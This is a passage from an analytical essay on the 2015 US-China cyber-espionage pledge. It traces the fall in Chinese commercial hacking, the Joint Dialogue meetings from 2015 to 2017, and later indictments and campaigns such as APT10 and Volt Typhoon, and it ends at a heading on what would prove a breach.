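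However, the MSS cannot have replaced all of the PLA's intrusions with its own. FireEye counted intrusions by every group it suspected of serving Chinese interests, so simply moving the work from the PLA to the MSS would have left the total roughly unchanged. The handover also seems to have been untidy. Just after the pledge, CrowdStrike caught several groups trying to break into companies, including Deep Panda, which researchers had linked to the military.

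A transfer of hacking from the army to the MSS explains some things that an army clean-up does not, particularly the attacks on healthcare and technology firms. Most likely, the MSS took over part of the commercial hacking and did it with fewer, better-chosen break-ins. The size of that part depends on how much the MSS managed to hide.

### Were the hackers hiding, or working elsewhere?

FireEye's chart would show the same decline if Chinese hackers had become better at hiding their work rather than cutting back. FireEye accepted that the remaining hackers had become more careful, and Segal warned that a lack of evidence did not prove there was no hacking. He also told the Christian Science Monitor that Chinese hackers might keep hacking at a level just low enough to avoid an American response. Clapper and colleagues expected China's reorganised cyber forces to become steadily harder to detect.

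But if concealment were the main cause, most of the groups should have changed their tools as they vanished. Some did, including one that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed a favourite in late 2014, although it kept using some of the exposed ones. Another used the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016 while it broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. American intelligence agencies, which do not rely on data from customers' networks, also saw a decline.

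The move to other countries is further evidence that better concealment does not fully explain the decline. Kaspersky detected Chinese groups in Russia, where hackers who had learned to avoid detection in America would presumably have avoided it too. FireEye followed one group that stopped attacking American victims after 2014 and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan instead. The group still used hacked servers in the United States, probably to launch its other operations. It appears to have chosen different targets without worrying much about being detected.

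Chinese hacking worldwide probably fell by less than the 90 percent that FireEye's total suggests. Russia is not on the company's list of 25 countries with confirmed compromises, so FireEye would have missed much of the increase that Kaspersky reported there. The difference hardly matters to American companies, since attacks on Russian targets don't affect their networks. But it does suggest that Beijing had moved some of its hackers to other targets.

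### How much credit does the pledge deserve?

The count shows no sudden drop in late September 2015, when an order from Xi to honour the pledge should have produced one. It fell by more than 65 between April 2014 and May 2016, but about 60 of that came before the beginning of September 2015, which leaves roughly a tenth of the fall for the period after the pledge. Late discovery distorts the count most in that period, and the PLA was being reorganised during the same months. The pledge probably caused some of the last tenth, but nobody can separate its effect from those of late discovery and the reorganisation.

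Counting the summer's drop as well, on the grounds that the negotiations and the visit belong with the pledge, would considerably raise the agreement's share of the decline. But most of the credit would then go to American pressure and Xi's wish for a successful trip, since he had not yet promised anything that summer.

The pledge more plausibly explains why hacking stayed low than why it fell. By October 2015 Xi's visit was over and Washington had shelved its sanctions, so Beijing had lost two of its immediate reasons for restraint, yet the hacking did not resume in the following months. Xi's public promise would have given any official who wanted to resume it a good reason to hesitate. But the clean-up of the army also discouraged hacking, and might have kept it low without the pledge.

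Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist in 2016, told MIT Technology Review that the agreement was "feasible to them" because China had already changed course. In his view, the agreement was largely a result of that change rather than its cause, which would also help explain why Xi gave in to such modest threats.

Later assessments of the agreement were more favorable than the 2016 data justify. Christopher Porter, who held McWhorter's title at FireEye after him, told Geller that it "definitely worked", and in 2018 Evanina credited it with a "lull", according to Defense One's *China Is Still Stealing America’s Business Secrets, US Officials Say* (2018). The lull began with an indictment and a purge of the army, and most of the hackers FireEye had been watching were already quiet by the time of the pledge.

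## What did the Joint Dialogue achieve between 2015 and 2017?

The Joint Dialogue first met on 1 December 2015, after most of the fall in Chinese hacking, so the meetings can at most have helped keep hacking low. The two governments held three rounds in just over a year and a fourth in October 2017 under a new name. They built some useful channels for dealing with ordinary cybercrime, but there is no public evidence that the meetings stopped any theft by either government's own hackers.

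### How the channel was meant to work

Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security and most senior police official, led the Chinese side at all four meetings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's official summary, *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), he brought officials from seven bodies to the first meeting. These included the foreign ministry, the Ministry of State Security and the Communist Party committee that oversees the police and courts, but not the People's Liberation Army. Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson brought officials from the State Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies.

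At the Joint Dialogue, the two sides mainly reviewed how each handled the other's requests for help. If American investigators traced an attack to a server in China, they would ask the Chinese police to look into it, and Chinese investigators could do the same with servers in the United States.

This arrangement is much better suited to crimes that both governments want to stop, such as online fraud, than to thefts in which the police would have to investigate their own government.

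### Washington, December 2015

At the first meeting, the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should answer. They also planned a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident to learn how the other side would handle it. They gave their officials until the next meeting to write procedures for the planned hotline, which had none yet. China Daily's *Beijing, Washington plan to set up hotline, launch law enforcement training program* (2015) reported that the hotline would connect ministers and vice-ministers, and that China would give 15 American law-enforcement staff a ten-day course in Beijing.

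The ministers reviewed progress on cases the two sides had chosen in September. The official summary names none of them, but Chinese state media named one, the OPM breach.

### The OPM arrests

China's state news agency, Xinhua, said in its report on the talks that the theft of the personnel records had "turned out to be a criminal case" and not a state-sponsored attack. *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible* (Poplin, 2015) cites both this report and a Washington Post story from the same day, which revealed that China had made arrests shortly before Xi's visit. American officials could not confirm that the people in custody were involved in the breach. One pointed out that China had a history of arresting people for things they had not done.

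The Americans had suspected the MSS since June. Some thought the hackers might have been MSS contractors who acted on their own, knowing that the ministry would want the data. If so, Beijing could truthfully say that it had not ordered the break-in, even though the MSS might have ended up with the data.

Xinhua's 2015 account of the OPM breach as cybercrime is hard to accept without more evidence, since the records were far more useful to spies than to ordinary criminals. It also fits poorly with what Shen Yi, a Fudan University academic close to China's internet regulator, wrote two years later. In an article translated by Laskai in *What Will the U.S.-China Cyber Relationship Look Like in the Trump Era?*, Shen treated the breach as intelligence gathering and complained that the United States wanted to present such cases as cybercrime.

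The arrests were convenient for Beijing. They let it signal cooperation to Washington before the summit without admitting to spying, and they concerned a kind of theft that the pledge does not forbid.

### Beijing, June 2016

Lynch and Johnson missed the second meeting, on 14 June, because of the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, two days earlier. Suzanne Spaulding, an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security, co-chaired it with Guo. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), the two sides now had procedures for the hotline and would test it before September. They also promised to exchange samples of malicious software regularly and to hold a second tabletop exercise before they next met.

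The United States and China chose five kinds of crime for joint police work: online theft of intellectual property for commercial gain, child pornography, terrorist use of the internet, email fraud against businesses, and firearms trafficking.

Progress on the basics was slow. Spaulding told reporters that she was "very pleased to have temporary email addresses" for sharing information and looked forward to permanent ones, according to Reuters' *U.S. sees progress in latest cyber talks with China* (2016). Setting up the temporary addresses had taken almost nine months, and some observers mocked the announcement.

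The email channel may have been more useful than it sounded. At unofficial talks in Beijing in January 2017, Chinese participants said it had handled more than 2,000 incidents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017). Most involved counterfeit websites, website security flaws, or botnets (networks of computers hijacked by criminals). Nobody outside the two governments could check the number or find out how many of the problems were fixed. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, also cites Chinese media reports that the two countries had worked together to shut down servers controlling botnets and to catch people suspected of sharing child pornography. None of this work concerned governments stealing for companies.

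### One meeting about norms

The senior experts group, which the 2015 agreement created to discuss rules of state behaviour, met in Washington on 11 May 2016. Wang Qun, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. *China, U.S. Talk Norms in Cyberspace* (Creemers, 2016) lists China's defence ministry among the participants, so the Chinese military establishment was represented in the talks on general rules but not in the reviews of cases.

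The experts discussed norms, international law and confidence-building measures. *US Focusing Intently on China's Cyber Commitments* (Ching, 2016) reported that the State Department gave few details and would not say how well China had kept its promises. *US China cyber group holds first talks September pact* (The Fiscal Times, 2016) reported that the group was supposed to meet twice a year and that the Chinese foreign ministry expected the next meeting within six months. There seems to be no public record of a second meeting. In October 2017 the two governments repeated their commitment to promote norms but did not mention the group.

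Military hacking remained especially hard to discuss. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) describes semi-official talks that November at which the Chinese side was unwilling to discuss military cyber operations. Segal blamed lingering anger over the 2014 indictment.

### Washington, December 2016

Lynch and Johnson returned for the third meeting on 7 December, six weeks before they left office. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), both sides renewed the pledge, which they had not done in the summaries of the first two meetings. They also agreed to keep using a joint status report on cybercrime cases to judge how well they were cooperating, and to tell each other whether the information they exchanged was useful. These were sensible steps for improving police work, but the two sides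 also recommended holding the dialogue "each year", half as often as the presidents had promised.

Guo said the dialogue had brought "tangible results", according to China's state radio broadcaster (CRI, 2016), but Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016) found that the outcomes largely affirmed existing practices. The official summaries partly support both descriptions, because the governments had carried out several of their smaller promises.

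| Promise | When they made it | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|
| First tabletop exercise | December 2015 | Took place in April 2016 |
| Second tabletop exercise | June 2016 | Missing from the December 2016 summary |
| Network-protection seminar | June 2016 | Took place in China in August 2016 |
| Seminar on terrorist use of the internet | June 2016 | Took place in China in November 2016 |
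| Working hotline | September 2015 | In operation by December 2016 |
| Roundtable with technology companies | December 2016 | Missing from the October 2017 summary |

### Did anyone use the hotline?

Both governments welcomed the launch of the hotline at their December 2016 meeting, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. They said they would "continue to use" it, which implies earlier use, but this could refer only to the test they had planned for the summer. No public account seems to identify an incident in which either side used it. This is weak evidence that neither did, because governments often keep such calls secret.

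The purpose of the hotline also shifted. In 2015 it was mainly a way to complain about an unanswered request. By October 2017 the two governments were describing it as a way to handle urgent problems arising from significant cybersecurity incidents. That would be useful in a crisis, but stealing a company's designs rarely causes an emergency serious enough for a minister to use a hotline.

### The Trump administration's version

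The next round was due in Beijing in June 2017, but President Donald Trump and Xi replaced the Joint Dialogue at their April summit at Mar-a-Lago. They created four new dialogues, including one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. That dialogue met in Washington on 4 October, when Guo met Attorney General Jeff Sessions and Elaine Duke, the acting homeland security secretary.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), the two governments restated the 2015 commitments, including the pledge, and declared that all the documents from the three earlier rounds remained valid. But hacking was now one of four subjects on the new dialogue's agenda. It was listed third, after the return of people whom the United States wanted to deport and the illegal drug trade, and before fugitives.

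The governments were also more precise about deportation than about cybercrime. They agreed that the authorities should issue travel documents within 30 days of confirming a deportee's identity, and to finish designing the process within three months. On cybercrime, they again promised "timely" responses, with no public deadline.

### The Boyusec request

At the October dialogue, the Justice Department asked China to investigate Boyusec, a cybersecurity company in Guangzhou, and stop its activities. In September an American grand jury had secretly indicted three men connected with the company for hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, a maker of satellite-navigation equipment. "We received no meaningful response," a department spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*. The department made the charges public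 in late November.

China had less than two months to answer, which is short for an international police request. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement, so Beijing could have treated the three men as ordinary criminals, much as it said it had done after the OPM breach. But analysts at Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence firm, were confident that Boyusec worked for the MSS. If they were right, the United States was asking China to investigate a contractor of its own intelligence service, which had been represented in Guo's delegation at the first meeting in 2015.

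The Boyusec case is the best public test of how the request system handled suspected state-backed hacking, and the system failed. The Justice Department then published the charges instead, which it could have done without any dialogue.

### How the meetings ended

The two governments had hoped to meet again in 2018 to measure their progress, but they do not appear to have done so, and neither seems to have announced that the talks were over. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reports that in July 2018 Chinese officials told James Lewis, the Washington cybersecurity specialist, that senior Americans were interested in resuming the talks, perhaps in September or October. By October, The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) described another round as hard to imagine in the atmosphere of the time. The two countries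 were in a trade war, and China had just pulled out of a separate dialogue between foreign-policy and defence chiefs.

Poor relations are probably only part of the explanation. The foreign-policy and defence chiefs did meet after all, on 9 November 2018 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Yang Jiechi and Wei Fenghe Attend the Press Conference*, 2018). The two governments could still hold high-level talks when they wanted to, but apparently neither considered cybersecurity important enough to hold them.

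### Accountability or paperwork?

Robert Silvers, the Department of Homeland Security's assistant secretary for cyber policy under Obama, made the case for the dialogue in *Will the Trump Administration Protect Hard-Won Progress with China on Cybersecurity?* (2017). He admitted that the meetings were "somewhat scripted affairs" but called them an "accountability mechanism". Chinese officials knew that every six months they would have to explain their country's actions to two members of the American cabinet, which gave them a reason to restrain hackers before each meeting.

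Hacking stayed low while the Joint Dialogue was meeting. FireEye's chief technology officer, Grady Summers, told Nextgov in November 2016 that the company had investigated an average of 35 cases of Chinese espionage against corporate clients each month in the years before the pledge, and three to ten a month since. But Xi's clean-up of the army could have kept the numbers down without any meetings, and the cabinet officers missed one of the three rounds.

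Silvers himself gives reasons to doubt that the meetings mattered much. He complained that China too often failed to cooperate properly with investigations, even though the ministers were supposed to review that cooperation. He also told the Los Angeles Times that China's cyber agreements were "fragile" and that Beijing might reconsider its restraint if it felt cornered on other issues. If so, China's behaviour depended more on its wider relationship with the United States than on Guo having to explain that behaviour twice a year.

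The police work alone made the dialogue worthwhile, and the meetings also gave American officials a regular occasion to show that they still cared about the pledge. The dialogue could not do much more without a threat behind it. At the semi-official talks in November 2017, the American side gave what Segal took to be a mild warning about "backsliding", and he heard no Chinese reply. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, told Mitchell in 2018 that the United States could formally notify China of a violation or impose sanctions. The US Trade Representative had by then accused China of breaking the pledge, but Washington had not publicly done either.

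## How and why did the restraint wear off?

American officials and security companies saw Chinese hackers returning to company networks in growing numbers from about late 2017, though some had never left. Prosecutors later described thefts during the months when FireEye's count was near its lowest, and one campaign that began before the pledge and continued after it.

### Boyusec and the Trimble files

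The Boyusec case, on which China gave the Justice Department no meaningful answer, included a theft that began about three months after the pledge. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* reports that the group took at least 275 megabytes of data from Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016. Trimble was developing satellite-navigation technology to make location data on mobile devices more accurate. In January 2016 Wu Yingzhuo, a founder of Boyusec, entered its network and took files on the unfinished project, including trade secrets. APT1 once took more than 20,000 times as much data from a single victim, but prosecutors said the Trimble files would have saved a competitor millions of dollars in research and development.

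The other two thefts are less useful for judging the pledge. The hackers read a prominent Moody's Analytics employee's email in 2013 and 2014, before the pledge, by setting his account to forward everything to them. They took about 407 gigabytes of data from Siemens in 2015, but the department's summary does not give the month, so that theft may also have come before the pledge.

The Trimble theft fits most of the pledge's wording, because the files were business secrets and their obvious use was in a rival product. A breach also requires government involvement, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of APT 3 threat actors* (2017) points out that prosecutors left out Boyusec's suspected link to the MSS. Without that link, the theft was an ordinary crime, and China's only failure was not helping to investigate it.

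### The trade findings of 2018

In March 2018, the US Trade Representative made the first official accusation that China had breached the agreement. Its report followed an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Hacking was one of four complaints, along with pressure on American companies to hand over technology, unfair licensing rules and state-directed purchases of foreign firms. According to passages quoted in Asia Times, the investigators concluded that the Chinese government had "conducted and supported" intrusions into American commercial networks for more than a decade.

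Only hacking after September 2015 could be evidence of a breach. In July 2018, Mitchell noted that the trade office's only specific example from after the pledge was the Boyusec indictment. Christopher Painter, the former State Department official, said the report did not make it clear that China had violated the agreement. James Lewis said that "most people" thought the deal was holding. An unnamed industry source described a working consensus that observable theft had decreased but not stopped. The State Department would say only that it was monitoring China's adherence.

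In an update published on 20 November, the trade office said that China was still hacking American companies, and that the intrusions had become more frequent and sophisticated. It drew on private security companies' research and described hacking groups that had become active again. The office was defending tariffs at the time and had a strong reason to find that China hadn't changed, so its accusation is more credible where people outside the trade dispute agreed with it.

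Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's hacking division and then coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House, told a conference in San Francisco on 8 November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", as The Washington Times (2018) reported. He also said the deal had had "a marked impact", which makes him a more persuasive witness than someone who had always dismissed it. He described the change as gradual, saying "I don't know that a switch was flipped" but that China's behaviour had eroded over the past year.

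Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of CrowdStrike, said at the same event that Chinese attacks had fallen by more than 90 percent in the months after the deal and had risen again during the previous year. The new targets included law firms, insurers, manufacturers and biotechnology companies. His account of the fall is hard to reconcile with FireEye's, in which most of the decline came before the pledge, but his timing for the later rise matches Joyce's.

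Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, had said a week earlier that Chinese economic espionage was increasing "rapidly". He was announcing charges against Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, over secrets that employees had allegedly carried out of the American company Micron. That is a serious accusation, but the pledge covers only theft by hacking. (A federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.)

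### APT10 and the service providers

The US government made its most detailed case on 20 December 2018. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong belonged to a group that security researchers call APT10, worked for a company called Huaying Haitai, and acted "in association with" the Ministry of State Security's Tianjin bureau.

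From about 2014 the group broke into managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems. It first installed malware disguised as part of the operating system, then stole administrators' passwords. Because a provider's administrators can log in to its clients' machines, one break-in gave the hackers access to many companies' networks. They packed the files they wanted into encrypted archives and moved them through the provider's computers, or through another client's, before sending them out. A company watching for traffic to an unfamiliar server might have seen only what looked like its contractor's normal activity.

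The campaign continued into 2018. Its victims, in at least 12 countries, included a bank, a biotechnology company, a mining company, a car-parts supplier and a drilling company. In a separate campaign that began in about 2006, the same group took hundreds of gigabytes of data from technology companies and government bodies, including two NASA centres. It also stole the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel.

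The Navy records were legitimate targets under the pledge. A car-parts supplier is much harder to explain as a national-security target. Unlike in the Boyusec case, prosecutors also named a Chinese government agency. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hackers had given "China's intelligence service" access to business information, but prosecutors identified no Chinese company that received it.

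Even so, Rosenstein (2018), in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said that the alleged activity "violates the commitment" China had made. He inferred the hackers' purpose from their victims, many of which worked in the ten industries promoted by Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan. Mandiant had made the same kind of inference in 2013 from an equally broad list of industries. This evidence is indirect, but an intelligence service that spends years collecting the secrets of car-parts and mining companies probably plans to pass them to someone who can use them.

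US allies also blamed China, though mostly without the word "violates". The Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018) blamed APT10, "acting on behalf of" the MSS, for theft of commercial secrets. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* (2018) says this was the first time Britain had publicly blamed part of the Chinese government for a hacking campaign. It adds that Britain's cybersecurity agency had published advice on 3 April 2017 on how to resist the campaign. So security officials knew about the attacks on service providers more than a year before Lewis reported that most people thought the deal was holding.

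Not every case the Justice Department announced that autumn was evidence of a breach. In October it charged officers of the MSS's Jiangsu bureau, and hackers working for them, over break-ins at companies that made parts for an airliner engine. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to build a similar engine at the time. Such a theft would fit the pledge's wording very closely, but the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge.

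### Vaccines, email servers and hackers for hire

In July 2020 prosecutors charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, two former students at the same Chinese university, with hacking hundreds of victims over more than ten years. The charges described in the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* include conspiring to steal trade secrets, such as source code and the chemical structures of drugs, from at least eight victims. They sometimes worked for the MSS and sometimes for themselves. In at least one case they threatened to publish a victim's source code unless it paid them in cryptocurrency.

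The press concentrated on COVID-19, but on that subject prosecutors alleged only that the two men had looked for weak points in the networks of companies working on vaccines, tests and treatments, not that they had stolen a vaccine. Even a successful theft would have been hard to classify, because a government in a pandemic wants vaccines for its own population, which is a public purpose, while the company that makes them gains a product it can sell.

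A year later the Justice Department charged three officers of the MSS's Hainan bureau and a hacker who worked with them over intrusions between 2011 and 2018, whose targets included research on an Ebola vaccine. Prosecutors said that some of the stolen information was meant to help Chinese state-owned companies win contracts abroad, for example to build high-speed railways. The pledge forbids a government agency from stealing to help its country's companies win contracts, so any of these thefts that came after September 2015 would have broken it. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) described much of the charged activity as standing "in stark contrast" to China's commitments.

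On the same day, 19 July 2021, the White House blamed hackers affiliated with the MSS for a much larger operation. The hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, the software that many organisations use to run their own email, before Microsoft issued a fix. They compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks, mostly belonging to private companies, and left small programs that let them return. The FBI removed some of these programs from victims' machines in April 2021 with a court's permission, but it did not remove any other malware the hackers had installed.

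Whether the Exchange attacks broke the pledge depends on which secrets the hackers took and for whom, and the White House did not say. The attacks are often cited as proof that the pledge had collapsed. They were reckless and expensive to clean up, but the pledge does not forbid reckless hacking. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accuse of taking part in the Exchange attacks and, in 2020, of hacking American universities for COVID-19 research on the orders of the MSS's Shanghai bureau. A trial may show more clearly what the agency wanted.

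In February 2024, somebody published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, which made it clearer how such work is commissioned. Its customers included the police, the MSS and the PLA. American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two police officers in March 2025. They said that i-Soon billed about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes hacked a target on its own initiative and then looked for an agency to buy the results. Most of the known targets were foreign governments, telephone companies, journalists, religious groups and critics of Beijing. The 2015 pledge covered only the theft of business secrets for commercial advantage, so it did not prohibit hacking dissidents, though that may be worse.

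| Case | Alleged period | Alleged government link | Under the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec: Trimble | December 2015 to March 2016 | None in the indictment | Banned if an agency was behind it |
| APT10: service providers | 2014 to 2018 | MSS, Tianjin | Probably banned in part |
| Hainan group | 2011 to 2018 | MSS, Hainan | Banned where it was seeking contracts for companies after September 2015 |
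| Li and Dong | More than ten years, to 2020 | MSS, Guangdong, for some of the work | Depends on the theft |
| Exchange attacks | 2021 | MSS affiliates | Purpose unknown |
| i-Soon | Charges cover 2016 to 2023 | Police and MSS | Mostly allowed |
| Salt Typhoon | From at least 2021 | Companies serving the MSS and PLA | Allowed |
| Volt Typhoon | From early 2019 or before | State-sponsored | Not covered |

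### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

The two Chinese hacking campaigns that have most alarmed Washington since 2023 fall outside the agreement. A group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon carried out one of them, breaking into telephone and internet companies around the world, including at least nine in the United States. It collected call records and, in some cases, the conversations of senior politicians. The victims were companies, but the hackers wanted their customers' communications, and listening to a foreign government's telephone calls is one of the most traditional forms of espionage.

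Volt Typhoon entered the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies and took little of commercial value. American agencies concluded in February 2024 that it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war, a form of sabotage the pledge did not cover.

These campaigns have made commercial theft harder to track, because most recent assessments combine it with other kinds of intrusion. CrowdStrike reported in early 2025 that hacking of all kinds by Chinese groups had risen by 150 percent in 2024, and by twice that in some industries. The American intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2025 likewise ranked China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to government and company networks. The trade office's more specific review of May 2024 found that China had persisted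 with cyber theft and other means of acquiring foreign technology, and in some cases had become more aggressive. No public study since FireEye's has counted intrusions in a way that would show whether commercial theft has returned to its level of early 2014.

### Beijing's answer

China has never accepted that it broke the pledge. After the APT10 charges, the foreign ministry told the United States to stop its "slanderous smears" and called the accusations "self-deception", according to Reuters, as quoted by HSToday. It answered the Exchange accusation in July 2021 by saying the CIA had been hacking Chinese aviation, oil and internet companies for 11 years. Chinese agencies have also claimed the Americans invented Volt Typhoon.

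In December 2024 China made an accusation that bears directly on the pledge. Its national computer emergency centre said it had dealt with two attacks by a suspected American intelligence agency, one on an institute that designs advanced materials and the other on a large energy-technology company. It said the attackers had stolen large amounts of commercial secrets, but did not say that any American company had received them. Washington reads the pledge as permitting such theft if the material is wanted for national security, so China's complaint, like most of the American ones, does not establish a breach.

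### Why did it come back?

The end of the PLA's reorganisation could explain the timing. If upheaval in the army had kept its hackers quiet in 2016, they should have been ready to work again by 2017 or 2018, roughly when Joyce and Alperovitch noticed the change. But the hackers charged over commercial theft in the following years mostly worked with the MSS. The main PLA case concerned Equifax, a credit-reporting company, from which four officers allegedly took personal data on about 145 million Americans in 2017. They were also charged with stealing trade secrets, but most of what they took would be more useful to spies than to companies. In 2018 the security company McAfee found hackers using malware that researchers had previously traced to the Chinese military, but another group could easily have reused the military's code.

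The evidence for the MSS is much stronger. Prosecutors linked its regional bureaus to a series of cases, most of which involved private companies or freelancers. John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's national security work in 2020, said that China gave criminals a safe haven in return for their being "on call" to the state. Under this arrangement, hackers were again using state work to make money for themselves, a practice that Xi's clean-up of the army was supposed to end. The arrangement also suited the pledge's ambiguous wording, since an agency can buy from a contractor without asking what else he does.

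However, the MSS did not simply take over the PLA's work after 2015. APT10 had been hacking since about 2006 and began targeting the service providers a year before the pledge. If prosecutors have the dates right, it continued throughout. Xi either did not order the MSS to stop, ordered it to stop and was disobeyed, or accepted that its thefts served national security.

Burke mentions the view that Beijing endorsed the promise because it helped with army reforms already under way, and never intended to keep it for long. APT10's record supports a narrower version, that the army's restraint was real but the MSS never showed much. Joyce had access to the NSA's secret intelligence and, by November 2018, good reason to be harsh, but he still thought the agreement had made a difference.

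Burke also suggests that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal promise to Obama, which lapsed when Trump took office. China's behaviour in 2017 counts against this. It made similar promises to Australia in April and Canada in June, and restated the original one to the Trump administration in October. Repeating a promise takes little effort, but a government that thought the pledge had lapsed could easily have chosen not to restate it.

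The trade war began slightly too late to have started China's return to commercial hacking. Washington opened the Section 301 investigation in August 2017 and imposed the first tariffs in July 2018, by which time, according to Joyce, China's compliance had already been eroding for months. The tariffs may well have made things worse, because Xi had made the pledge partly to protect a good relationship with Washington, and by mid-2018 that relationship had deteriorated badly. In July 2018 Painter still expected China to hold back even if the trade conflict intensified, because it had made the same promise to other countries, but in November Joyce said China was well outside the limits of the agreement.

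The tariffs also gave Beijing little new reason to stop hacking. According to Asia Times, White House trade adviser Peter Navarro said the estimate of harm on which they were based left out cyber theft. Since the size of the tariffs did not depend on hacking, China could not expect to reduce them by hacking less. The trade deal the two countries signed in January 2020 required each to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade-secret theft in its own law, but it did not mention the 2015 pledge or hacking by governments.

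"Made in China 2025" explains the choice of victims better than the timing. Beijing published the plan in May 2015, so officials already wanted foreign technology in those industries when hacking was at its lowest. Demand may have grown as deadlines approached and American export controls made some products harder to buy. But China wanted foreign technology before, during and after the decline in hacking, so something else must have changed.

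American attention did change. The last dialogue took place in October 2017. Joyce left the White House in May 2018, and the administration then abolished his job. British officials were warning companies about the attacks on service providers in April 2017, but the United States and its allies did not publicly blame China until December 2018. An MSS officer watching for a reaction during those 20 months would have seen very little. Painter pointed out that it had taken two years of pressure to get China to negotiate in 2015.

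The MSS's freedom and Washington's inattention probably explain most of the hacking's return. Beijing had restrained the army for its own reasons, the MSS had kept hacking on a smaller scale, and nobody imposed serious consequences for doing more. The trade war then removed whatever goodwill was left. Burke's point about technology with both civilian and military uses helps explain how officials could justify this to themselves, because a satellite or a processor is easier to describe as a matter of national security than a railway contract is.

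### Did Washington declare a breach?

Rosenstein's statement of December 2018 is the closest the United States has come to saying that China broke the 2015 commitments. On the same day, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Secretary of Homeland Security Kirstjen Nielsen used more cautious language. Their statement, *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* (2018), said only that the United States "is concerned that this activity violates" the commitments. Nine days earlier, officials had said that several agencies would condemn China together and cite the pledge, according to *Trump administration to condemn China over hacking and economic espionage* (Nakashima and Lynch 2018). The agencies did so, but they did not give the same answer on whether China had broken the pledge.

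Washington does not seem to have withdrawn from the pledge or, at least in public, formally notified Beijing of a violation. The agreement had no procedure for declaring a breach, so no one had to decide whether China had broken it.

The United States responded mainly by indicting hackers and publishing accusations jointly with allies. These had some value as evidence, but almost none of the defendants has appeared in an American court. In July 2021 the United States blamed China for the Exchange attacks, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US blames China for Microsoft hack and other cyber schemes*, but imposed no sanctions. The European Union had been tougher over the service-provider attacks, freezing the assets of Huaying Haitai and two men, including Zhang Shilong, in July 2020.

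The US Treasury began to sanction Chinese hackers and their employers in 2024 and early 2025, including a company it linked to Salt Typhoon. But in 2015 Beijing had been worried by the threat of sanctions on large companies that used stolen secrets, and Washington appears never to have imposed such sanctions on a Chinese company.

By late 2025 Washington was hesitating to sanction even the hackers. The Financial Times reported in December that the administration had halted plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon to avoid endangering the trade truce that Trump and Xi had agreed in October. The following June, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), the administration was also holding back trade restrictions on more than 100 Chinese companies to avoid escalating tensions. An interagency committee had approved the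 restrictions the year before. One of the companies was DeepSeek, an AI company that OpenAI has accused of copying its models. These restrictions were not a punishment for hacking, but the delay shows how much Washington was prepared to postpone to keep relations calm. The October truce included no public promise about hacking like the one Washington received in 2015 in return for shelving sanctions.

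## How could anyone tell whether the pledge was being kept?

Obama promised on 25 September 2015 to watch whether words led to actions, but he had no inspectors to send. The agreement gave neither government the right to examine the other's computers, question its hackers or see its records. Harold and colleagues noted that the two sides had not set up a monitoring system whose results both would accept, and had not discussed how to create one. Checking therefore depended on attributing intrusions to their source. American intelligence agencies did some of this work in secret, threat-intelligence firms did some in public, and victims contributed what they found on their own networks.

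Four days after the announcement, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his agencies were in "trust but verify" mode, a phrase President Ronald Reagan had used about arms control with the Soviet Union. At the same hearing Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, called the agreement a confidence-building measure, not a treaty, and said the Chinese had to prove they were serious. Reagan's 1987 missile treaty let inspectors visit named bases and count what they found. Hackers, by contrast, need little more than computers and an internet connection, and they often work through other people's servers. Harold and colleagues thought compliance might be even harder to verify in cyberspace than in another country's nuclear programme.

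### What would prove a breach?

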